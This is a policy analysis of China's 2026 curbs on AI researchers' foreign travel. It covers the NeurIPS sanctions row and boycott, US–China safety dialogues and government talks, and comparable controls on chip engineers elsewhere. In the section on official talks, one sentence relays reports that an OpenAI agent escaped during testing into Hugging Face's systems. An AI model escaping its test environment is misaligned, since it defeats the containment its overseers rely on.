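An AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC on the SDN list. This is probably a mix-up with the list of companies under investment restrictions. The difference matters because NeurIPS must refuse papers from anyone on the SDN list but may accept them from a company that faces only investment restrictions. According to the timeline, no Chinese universities were publicly on the SDN list.

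Two days after the handbook appeared, the China Computer Federation told Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it, such as reviewing. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Jiang Nan, of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also declined to review for NeurIPS for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global.

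The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body for scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, that it would no longer accept applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026. It redirected the money to conferences in China, or to foreign ones that "respect the rights and interests of Chinese scholars". It also stopped recognising papers accepted by NeurIPS 2026 as "representative achievements" in applications for its own projects.

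CAST did not forbid anyone to attend, and it said it would still recognise the papers' academic influence if the relevant Chinese societies evaluated them fairly. The measures could prevent a doctoral student who needed a grant for the flight to Sydney from going, but would have little effect on an Alibaba engineer whose employer was paying.

NeurIPS backed down the same day. Its apology came soon after CAST's announcement, according to Reuters journalist Baptista. The organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, took responsibility for the error and replaced the link. They said they had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

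Under the final rule on NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* page, the conference cannot accept or publish work from an SDN, or from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with one. It will consider submissions from institutions that appear only on the other lists. Most of the Chinese companies that had reason for alarm in March should therefore be able to submit, although the word "affiliated" still leaves the organisers some discretion.

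The apology dealt with the original complaint, but CAST did not promise in its statement to restore the funding if NeurIPS changed its policy. The statement applies only to the 2026 conference, so its direct effect on travel may end with the Sydney meeting.

CAST objected to Americans shutting Chinese scientists out of a conference, whereas the travel approval requirement lets Chinese officials keep some of them at home. A researcher could therefore support the boycott and still resent the curbs.

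### Reasons a researcher might miss NeurIPS

The curbs are only one possible cause of Chinese absences in December. The table shows the pattern that each cause would probably produce.

| Cause | People most affected | Sites affected | Likely effect on papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approval requirement | Leading staff of private AI companies | All three | Little; a co-author can present |
| Boycott | Members of Chinese scientific societies | All three | Fewer submissions and reviewers |
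| Loss of CAST funding | Academics and students who depend on it | All three | Some authors choose another conference |
| American visa and border problems | Chinese citizens in many kinds of job | Atlanta | Little; authors can choose another site |
| Cost of travel | Students and small laboratories | All three | Little |

A fall in Chinese submissions would point to the boycott, because the curbs stop people from travelling but not from submitting papers. If Chinese researchers were absent only from Atlanta, that would point to American policy or the difficulty of getting there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that daily flights between China and the United States were still below 30% of their pre-pandemic level.

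The most informative evidence would come from companies such as Alibaba. If students or foreign co-authors presented these companies' papers in Sydney while senior professors from Chinese universities attended as usual, the approval requirement would be a plausible explanation. This wouldn't prove it, because junior researchers often present their own work and senior ones skip conferences for many reasons.

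ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, met in Seoul in July 2026, about six weeks after Bloomberg's first report. It offers a better test of the curbs than NeurIPS because CAST's funding cut did not apply to it, Seoul is a short flight from Beijing, and nobody needed an American visa. Comparing how many Alibaba and DeepSeek authors presented in person there and at earlier ICML meetings could reveal a change. However, officials might have approved nearby trips more readily than trips to Sydney.

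By early December, no named company researcher appears to have said publicly that officials stopped them from attending a conference. Records of refused trips would miss part of the restrictions' effect, because researchers who expect trouble may never apply, and others may receive permission too late to attend. 黃 relays Bloomberg's view that the restrictions could have a chilling effect on China's technology industry.

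### What a trip adds to a published paper

A researcher who stays in Hangzhou misses little of the written record of NeurIPS, because anyone there can read a paper on the day it appears. The conference also planned to put notebooks, demonstrations and short videos from a new education track in an open repository.

Researchers who cannot travel to a conference miss the conversations about the work presented there. At a poster session, a researcher can ask why the authors abandoned an obvious alternative, and may hear about three months of failed experiments that the paper leaves out. The author might answer the same question by email, but people are often less willing to put a failure, or a doubt about a colleague's result, in writing.

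Li, the Rajaratnam School analyst who warned in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that "the tacit layer" stops moving, describes the wider trend as segmentation. Li predicts that elite researchers will remain the most mobile, but the approval list could prove this wrong because it restricts the elite. Chinese students may then be freer to attend conferences than their supervisors, although students have less know-how and fewer contacts to share.

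A short conference may matter most because people who meet there may later write a paper together, spend a summer in the same laboratory or recommend each other's students.

Some evidence suggests that conferences lead to joint research. Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans at the last moment. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Campos, Leon and McQuillin compared scholars who had been due to attend with scholars at a similar meeting that went ahead. They found that the cancellation made people about 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant.

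The result may not apply exactly to AI, where researchers share code and work together online more than political scientists do. The curbs also keep a few people away from a conference instead of cancelling it for everyone. But those few may be the people others most want to meet, so their absence could prevent many introductions.

Conferences are also job markets. NeurIPS runs a careers site and sells space to exhibitors, many of which come to recruit. The curbs would keep senior staff away from these recruiters, which would benefit a government worried about poaching. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article complains that the restrictions may reduce the flow of Chinese talent and capital to Australia and its neighbours. Australian universities and companies might otherwise have met some of those people in Sydney.

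Chinese companies also lose chances to recruit. A research director at Alibaba who cannot go to Sydney cannot have dinner with Chinese doctoral students from Stanford or Toronto who are deciding whether to return to China. A personnel manager can go instead, but will be less able to answer questions about the research.

### US–China co-authorship before the curbs

Growth in joint AI research between the United States and China had slowed well before 2026. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of AI publications with authors in both countries had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and was far higher than for any other pair of countries. But the number rose by only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021, the slowest annual growth since 2010.

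More recent figures from NeurIPS suggest a plateau in US–China co-authorship. The magazine WIRED counted 134 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among 4,497 in 2024 (3.0%), and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%). These shares are small given that each country supplies a large fraction of the conference's authors.

The two counts are not directly comparable, since the AI Index covered publications across the field and WIRED covered one selective conference. Both also depend on the institutions that authors list. A student who moves from Beijing to California during a project may list both universities, and the paper then counts as international even if all its authors were at the same university when the project began. A Chinese engineer who works permanently at Google counts only as American.

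The 2021 slowdown is easier to attribute to the pandemic, which closed China's borders, and to growing American suspicion of scientific ties with China. The curbs cannot explain any of these figures, which all predate 2026.

Co-authorship will also be slow to reflect the curbs. Many papers at NeurIPS 2026 came from relationships that began years ago, and researchers who already trust each other can finish a project by video. The loss would come later, from collaborations that never started. The loss might be small in the overall figures, even if it mattered to companies such as DeepSeek, because the new requirement covers private companies and university researchers write many of the joint papers.

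### Unofficial safety dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists also meet to discuss how to prevent AI disasters. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Its founders were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

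The scientists have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London since October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They discuss risks in person and draft a joint statement. Scientists can use such meetings to test ideas that officials are not ready to endorse, because no one there is committing a government to anything.

The London meeting took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, five weeks before Bloomberg's first report. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* confirms that Yao and Zhang both attended. The participants called on governments to recognise the shared threat from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited technical ability could gain some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

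If the travel approval requirement began at the start of 2026, it did not stop Yao and Zhang, two of China's most prominent AI scientists, from discussing these dangers in London. But they attended as university professors, and the requirement reportedly covers private companies, so their trip is weak evidence about whether a DeepSeek engineer could have gone.

Professors dominate the dialogues. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* profiles Yao, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate at the University of Toronto, among others. Company leaders have sometimes joined them. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), took part in the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, which did not require him to leave China.

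Participants in a dialogue without company staff can still agree on broad principles, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons. Practical questions are harder for them, because professors may not know how a company tests a model before release, which warning signs its engineers ignore under deadline pressure, or how long it would take to withdraw a dangerous system. Withdrawal is an especially difficult question for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

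No public account suggests that the curbs have caused any of these dialogues to be cancelled or moved. The London meeting came too early to be a good test of the curbs' effect. The next meeting outside China would be a better test, especially if the organisers invited researchers from Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### Official talks on advanced AI

The two governments have met much less often. The deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the last official AI dialogue before 2026 was in May 2024. At that meeting, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to relax its export controls.

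Trump and Xi agreed to begin a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were unsure how much the new channels would achieve. Officials held talks on AI in New York in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language that reveals little about the talks.

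On 25 September, after the two presidents met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Its next meeting was due by November. The two sides also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

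The plans became more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's announcement of the agreement. It is unclear whether experts also exchanged testing methods.

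Public accounts of the talks name political leaders and officials but no company researchers. The governments also haven't explained who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel would need someone who understands the model involved, and in most cases that person would work for the company that built it.

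The curbs need not obstruct these talks, because Beijing both decides whether researchers may travel and chooses its own delegation. If it wanted a DeepSeek engineer to explain safety tests in Washington, it could approve the trip. But the engineer might be cautious about what to disclose, because the export rules can apply to conversation. Agreeing in advance on what the engineer may explain would help more than approving the trip alone.

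Warnings about incidents depend less on travel, because they have to arrive within hours and the people involved would phone or send a secure message. In an essay for Tsinghua CISS, Xiao cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu helped to bring it under control. If the reports are right, no Chinese engineer had to travel for the model to be of use.

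Xiao regards politics as a bigger obstacle than technology. In the essay, Xiao proposes starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, for example by agreeing on types of infrastructure that neither country's AI should attack. Xiao also asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions before they meet. The advice has had little effect in Washington, where the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit.

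### Meeting in China or online

The simplest way for a foreigner to meet someone on the approval list is to go to China. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, drew the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and Xi gave the keynote speech, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). But a gathering of political leaders is a poor substitute for NeurIPS, where a student can question the inventor of a method for half an hour.

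Academic conferences could add Chinese sites, as NeurIPS has added Atlanta and Paris. A satellite site in Shanghai, unlike one in Hong Kong, would let listed researchers attend without leaving the mainland. CAST's decision to move its NeurIPS money towards domestic conferences also gives Chinese scientists a reason to build up those meetings.

But moving the meeting to China would create travel problems for other people. Some American researchers would avoid China for fear of detention or of questions from their own government, and some employers would not let staff bring work laptops. Chinese researchers in the United States might hesitate most, since they could have trouble leaving China and then re-entering the United States. A Shanghai satellite might therefore bring listed researchers together with Europeans and Southeast Asians but leave out many researchers from the strongest American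 laboratories.

Attending remotely costs less than travelling and doesn't require crossing a border. A listed researcher can give a talk by video, answer questions and join a planned meeting afterwards. Chance encounters are harder to reproduce online. Private conversations are also harder, because either side may suspect that someone is recording the call. An afternoon session in Atlanta also takes place in the middle of the night in Hangzhou.

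Governments can also collect views in writing. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that before one international session on AI governance in the summer of 2026, organisers consulted the public for six months and received more than 1,500 submissions. An engineer at a Chinese company could contribute from home. However, written comments work better for discussing rules and principles than for sharing unfinished research, and the engineer's employer would probably want to approve them first.

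## Controls on chip engineers, and the claim that the chip war is now about people

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea had all placed controls on chip engineers by 2023, well before China's approval list was known abroad. People were therefore already part of the chip war, the American effort to deny China the most advanced semiconductors and the machines that make them. Several commentators in 2026 nevertheless saw China's travel curbs as a turning point, arguing that rivalry over chips had become rivalry over the people who build AI.

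### The claim as commentators made it

CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026), published a month after Bloomberg's first report, makes the boldest version of the claim in its headline. Its opening lines more cautiously describe a battle that went beyond chips, data and computing power and was "increasingly being fought over the researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs" behind AI. That wording suggests that people have joined chips among the things the two countries are fighting over, not that they have replaced technology, as the headline implies. The article also circulated as *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, so the two titles are not separate evidence of a trend.

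The Business Index's *China Is Now Locking Down Its Tech Talent Not Just Chips* (2026), a newsletter published the day after Order 841 took effect, said "It's not about chips this time" and that the new rules were about the people who design them. Alexander Yen, a doctoral student in international relations at Oxford, made the milder claim that China was "beginning to treat elite scientists and engineers as strategic assets" in a piece for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Sing Tao also wrote that the rivalry had spread to the movement of talent and to cross-border investment.

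Semafor pointed to pay as well as travel, reporting that ByteDance was offering its AI staff special stock options to stop them leaving and that a Chinese robotics startup had advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist. These offers show that skilled people are scarce but are mostly evidence of Chinese companies competing with one another.

The claim that the chip war is now about people dates back to at least October 2022, when eeNews Europe, a trade publication for electronics engineers, ran a story headlined "Chip war turns to personnel." The United States had just restricted what its own people could do for Chinese chipmakers.

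### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published sweeping limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The same package required "US persons" to get a licence for specific activities supporting the development or production of certain chips in China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, by the American law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists the individuals covered as citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The term also includes anyone physically in the United States.

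The rule closed a gap in the older controls, which applied mostly to American goods and technology. A Chinese plant could try to avoid those controls by buying equipment with no American content, but it might still need an experienced American engineer to install and maintain it. Under the new rule, that engineer needed a licence even if the United States had no jurisdiction over the equipment.

Equipment makers reacted within days. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. TechCentral's *ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers in China* (2022) reported that the company told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. According to eeNews Europe, the instruction covered US citizens, green card holders and foreigners living in the United States, and it applied to every Chinese customer while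 ASML worked out which plants the rule affected. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that three American suppliers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, had begun or were preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of memory chips.

Withdrawing these engineers could do quick damage because a chip plant runs around the clock and loses output whenever a machine stops. Their knowledge of how to find and fix faults is largely tacit, and the American government was restricting it four years before the curbs on Chinese AI staff became public.

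Chinese companies also employed Americans. Gordon (2022) wrote in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives, who might have to choose between their citizenship and their job. Evertiq, an electronics news site, estimated that 43 Americans held top executive posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Both figures are for people the rule might affect, not for those who left.

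The best-documented case is Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company that makes machines that etch circuits into silicon. In October 2022, it said its business was "operating as normal", according to the South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. The same article cited media reports that the Chinese companies Naura and Yangtze Memory had stood down American workers.

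The Americans at AMEC changed roles more slowly. Lilian Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that two directors, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, both naturalised US citizens, left the board some months after the rule. A Chinese director resigned with them, so the rule may not explain the whole change. Shen reported that two more US citizens, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as core technical personnel but remained employees. The stated reason was personal for all four Americans.

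AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, changed nationality instead. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that Yin, 82, gave up US citizenship to become a Chinese citizen again and planned to sell some shares to pay the resulting taxes. According to an AI-generated summary attached to the article, AMEC's annual reports listed him as American for 2022 and Chinese for 2024. The timing suggests that the rule played a part, although the company filing mentioned the change only to explain the share sale.

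*The US Talents Sanctions* (2022), from the Singapore research school RSIS, argued that the loss of American staff might cripple the Chinese chip industry in the short run and discourage Chinese specialists overseas from going home. AMEC, at least, kept growing. Its revenue was about 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, up 43.9% on a year earlier, according to the summary attached to Caixin's article. This growth is weak evidence of how losing American engineers affected the company, because the same controls made it harder for Chinese plants to buy American machines and so gave AMEC more customers.

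In October 2023, BIS narrowed the rule to avoid "unduly undermining the ability of U.S. persons to work" for American and allied companies, as quoted by Mondaq. As of August 2026, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), exempts individuals who work for a company based in the United States or a listed allied country, unless a Chinese parent owns most of that company. An American at a Dutch toolmaker therefore no longer needs a personal licence, though other controls still limit what the employer can ship.

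The rule still covers Americans employed by Chinese chipmakers when they authorise or carry out deliveries of certain items, or service equipment. BIS presumes it will refuse a licence, with some exceptions that it considers case by case. These provisions do not cover clerical work, published information or fundamental research.

The rule restricts work but not travel. An American engineer may fly to Shanghai, live there and lecture on published research, but needs a licence to service the machines in an advanced chip plant. The chip provisions don't cover training language models for Alibaba, although a separate prohibition on supporting Chinese military intelligence could apply to some AI work.

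### Taiwan's approval rule for state-funded technology

Taiwan's rule is much closer in form to the travel approval requirement, because it makes people ask permission before a trip. The act that governs Taiwan's relations with mainland China already required senior officials and people in sensitive government work to get approval before going there. In May 2022 the legislature amended the act to extend this requirement to people outside government who work on state-funded "national core key technologies". The amendment took effect on 28 April 2023, according to the official history of the act.

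The government has published the tests for deciding who needs approval. To qualify, a state-funded project must involve a technology on the Cabinet's public list and get more than half of its money from government bodies. The funding agency convenes at least five reviewers, including academics and industry experts, and invites the project's leader to explain the work. If the project qualifies, the agency sends the immigration authorities the names of the leader and the staff with access to the project's technical secrets. It must also notify the people it lists.

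The rule had little to apply to at first. The Cabinet published its first list of core technologies on 5 December 2023, more than seven months after the amendment took effect, according to *Investing In... 2026* (Mao, Yu and Tien, 2026). The list had 22 entries in fields including semiconductors, space, defence, agriculture and information security. The Cabinet revised it at the end of 2024.

A listed researcher who wants to visit the mainland must apply to a panel made up of the interior ministry, the National Security Bureau, the justice ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council and other relevant agencies. Article 9 of the act also requires the researcher to report to the funding body after returning. Chung and Chin (2023) note that the rule covers people who only change planes in China. Anyone who goes without approval faces a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $65,000 to $325,000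 at the exchange rate Taiwan News used in 2023).

The duty continues for three years after someone leaves the project. The immigration agency's register form has a column for the date each person's controls end. The act lets agencies lengthen the equivalent period for former officials but not for technology staff.

Because the rule depends on state funding, it misses much of Taiwan's chip industry. An engineer at TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, would not need approval to work on a process that the company funded itself. Before the amendment passed, the Economic Democracy Union, a Taiwanese civic group, argued that the proposed restrictions would not do enough to stop the theft of trade secrets and should cover more people (Taipei Times, 2021).

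The rule also covers only visits to China. A listed researcher can fly to Tokyo or San Francisco without asking permission, although secrets can leak there too. The rule could not have prevented the theft alleged in August 2025, when Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker.

Taiwan's government has tried to widen the controls on its own employees. The Taipei Times (2025) reported a proposal to require every public servant to get approval before visiting China, Hong Kong or Macau. As of January 2026, the act still exempted lower-ranking officials who had no access to sensitive matters.

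There is no good measure of what the approval rule has achieved. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, recorded that security agencies uncovered 31 cases in 2022 of Chinese companies operating in Taiwan without permission to recruit staff, and that the justice ministry handled 28 cases of illegal Chinese poaching in 2023. Different agencies produced the two figures, so they do not show that poaching fell. Both also describe recruitment inside Taiwan, which a travel rule does not prevent, because a Chinese company with a disguised office near TSMC can hire engineers who never leave the island. *China targets Taiwan chip expertise* (Cygnus, 2026) reports a warning from the National Security Bureau that China was still seeking the island's chip technology and talent.

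### South Korea's contracts with designated experts

South Korea leaves controls on chip engineers mainly to employers. Its special act on national high-tech strategic industries, in force since August 2022, applies to technologies that the government designates as strategic, beginning with chips, displays and batteries. A company that holds such a technology can have key staff designated as specialists and sign contracts with them. These contracts may bar specialists from joining a foreign competitor for a set period and require them to tell the company about a new job after they leave.

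Under the travel check, a company that fears a specialist will take technology abroad can ask the industry ministry for that person's entry and exit records. The records may show that someone who claimed to have retired is spending half of each month overseas. The check doesn't stop specialists from leaving the country, and they don't need permission to travel for a conference or a holiday.

Unlike Taiwan's and China's rules, the contract gives South Korean engineers a chance to negotiate. A sought-after designer can ask for money in return for accepting the limits, but a less senior engineer may feel unable to refuse an employer. Korean courts can decline to enforce a limit on changing jobs if it lasts too long, covers too much or gives the employee nothing in return.

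Such limits can be enforced late, as happened with an older kind of contract, the ordinary employment agreement. In February 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former researcher at the memory-chip maker SK Hynix to stop working for its American rival Micron, and set a penalty of 10 million won (about $7,500) for each day the researcher failed to comply. The researcher had promised not to join a competitor for two years after leaving. Only about five months of that period remained when the court ruled, and the researcher had already had time to pass on a good deal of know-how. A contract under the special act could run into the same delay.

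Leaks themselves carry stronger penalties. As passed in 2022, the act set a minimum of five years in prison for unlawfully taking a designated technology abroad. There appears to be no public count of the specialists companies have designated, so it is hard to tell whether the contracts are common or most firms still rely on ordinary agreements and criminal law.

### The four controls compared

The table sets these rules beside China's travel approval requirement. The entries for China describe what was publicly known by early December 2026.

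| | China: AI staff | United States: chip staff | Taiwan: state-funded technology | South Korea: strategic industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | Yes, in federal regulations | Yes, with a public list of technologies and a funding test | Yes, in the act and a public list of technologies |
| Consent or contract | None reported | Neither | Neither, but the duty comes with certain state-funded projects | Contract between expert and employer |
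| Who decides | Unnamed government agencies | Commerce Department, on each licence | Panel led by the interior ministry | Employer and expert agree the limits; the industry ministry handles requests for travel records |
| Destinations | All foreign travel | No limit on travel; covers work for chipmakers in China and certain other places | Mainland China, including transit | No limit on travel; contracts cover jobs with foreign competitors |
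| Appeal | No known procedure | Administrative appeal against a refused licence | Administrative appeal, then the courts | Courts can review the contract |
| Penalty | Not public | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches | Fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million | Court orders and damages for breach of contract; prison for leaking technology |

Taiwan's rule is the most similar to China's, since both require approval before a trip and can cover people in private companies. But Taiwanese engineers can find out in advance whether a project will restrict their travel, and can turn it down, while Chinese engineers can only guess which work will attract officials' attention. Taiwan's limits also end three years after an engineer leaves the project, whereas nobody has said when a name comes off China's approval list.

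Both governments were trying to stop know-how from reaching a rival, but the American rule drove some Americans out of technical jobs in China, while the travel approval requirement keeps Chinese researchers at home. Yin escaped the American rule by changing nationality. A Chinese researcher covered by the travel requirement would generally have to leave China before doing the same, and leaving requires approval.

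None of the three foreign rules requires a spouse or child to ask permission to travel.

### How far the claim holds

The claim is wrong if it means that people have replaced chips. Washington tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026, in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, which suggests that it still thinks chips matter. Beijing has been working just as hard to escape the restrictions. Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, describes DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April as part of a push for a self-sufficient AI industry, from models and software to domestic chips.

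Access to chips also affects where researchers want to work, because an engineer without enough computing power cannot test many ideas. This is one reason some Chinese founders have moved to large companies.

The shortage of chips may have made people more valuable. A laboratory with weaker chips has less room for waste than one with plenty of the best hardware, so it depends more on engineers who can make a training run succeed at the first attempt, and it has more to lose when they leave. On this view, American chip controls intensified the rivalry over people, and the two contests reinforce each other.

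The weaker claim that people are now part of the contest too is true, but they were already part of it before 2026. The 2022 American rule treated engineers as a channel through which technology reached China. China was also restricting some chip staff before it restricted AI researchers, if the executive who spoke to Sing Tao is right about having needed approval for several years.

The rivalry extends beyond chips and AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators expected Order 841 to affect engineers in batteries, solar panels and rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. One columnist said that foreign companies had got round China's export controls by hiring Chinese engineers to build identical factories in Vietnam, India or Mexico. Chinese experts had also helped rare-earth projects in Australia and Texas solve purity problems. China leads these industries and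 others want its know-how, so it has much the same reason to restrict engineers as the United States had in chips.

The 2026 curbs go further than the earlier controls on chip engineers in three ways. They cover private AI companies whether or not the state paid for the work, they depend on a list that nobody outside the government can read, and they extend to some executives' families.

The family restrictions have a precedent in China's rare-earth industry. Asia Times reports that authorities in parts of China began testing controls on key staff at state-owned rare-earth producers in 2025, after many senior executives had left. Relatives had to apply well before travelling abroad, and employees had to tell the Communist Party about their children's plans to study overseas. Former staff could not work for similar foreign companies for three years. If this account is accurate, officials took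 a measure designed for state companies in one strategic industry and applied it to private executives in another.

### Whether open societies should copy the controls

Yen argues that Australia, the United States and their partners should compete for researchers without restricting them as China does. Yen says these countries became scientific centres because talented people could "come, work, collaborate, and leave". The freedom to leave helps persuade people to come, so a government that removed it would lose some of the talent it was trying to keep. Yen calls controls as strict as China's "unthinkable" in a Western democracy and warns against turning open societies into "gilded cages".

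Yen would rather give researchers reasons to stay. The article recommends more public research funding, fewer bureaucratic and security obstacles to movement, and a visa that would let AI specialists move easily among Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence pact. Yen cites a 2021 study which found that professional opportunities, lifestyle, the political climate and personal relationships all influenced where leading researchers wanted to work. A government can improve some of these, but not by refusing permission to travel.

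The American record supports Yen. Of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the Carnegie study, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, without exit controls to keep them there. But recent American policy has moved away from Yen's advice. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration has made it harder for firms to recruit abroad while Beijing is courting leading scientists.

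Yen's claim that the West has lost little talent is less convincing. The article says no high-profile moves from Western to Chinese AI companies have been publicly reported, but Jiang Lu and Qiao Siyuan had both worked at Google before joining ByteDance.

Taiwan is the hardest case for Yen's argument. It is a democracy, yet it requires some researchers to ask permission before visiting China, its main rival. China is much larger, shares Taiwan's language, claims its territory and has tried for years to recruit its engineers. Better research grants may not be enough when a competitor can offer several times an engineer's salary, and one successful recruitment could give China knowledge that took a decade to build. The Economic Democracy Union wanted stricter travel controls for this reason, and an open society in Taiwan's position might reasonably decide that it cannot rely only on making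 itself attractive to engineers.

Taiwan's rule is a strong counterexample to the idea that democracies never restrict such travel. The case for adopting the rule elsewhere is weaker, because there is little evidence that it has stopped secrets from leaving Taiwan, and illegal recruiters can avoid it by working on the island. Taiwan's example also does not support a secret list or restrictions on children. Its rule covers only one destination and mostly publicly funded projects, and Taiwan tells people when they are on the list.

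Yen's safeguards, such as cooling-off periods after publicly funded training, are restrictions too. They could be fair if researchers knew the terms before accepting the money. Yen also asks institutions to consider "flight risk" when deciding whom to hire or train, which would be much harder to do fairly. A laboratory guessing who might move to China would be tempted to judge people by nationality or ethnicity, which Yen rules out. Turning researchers away would also give them another reason to move there.
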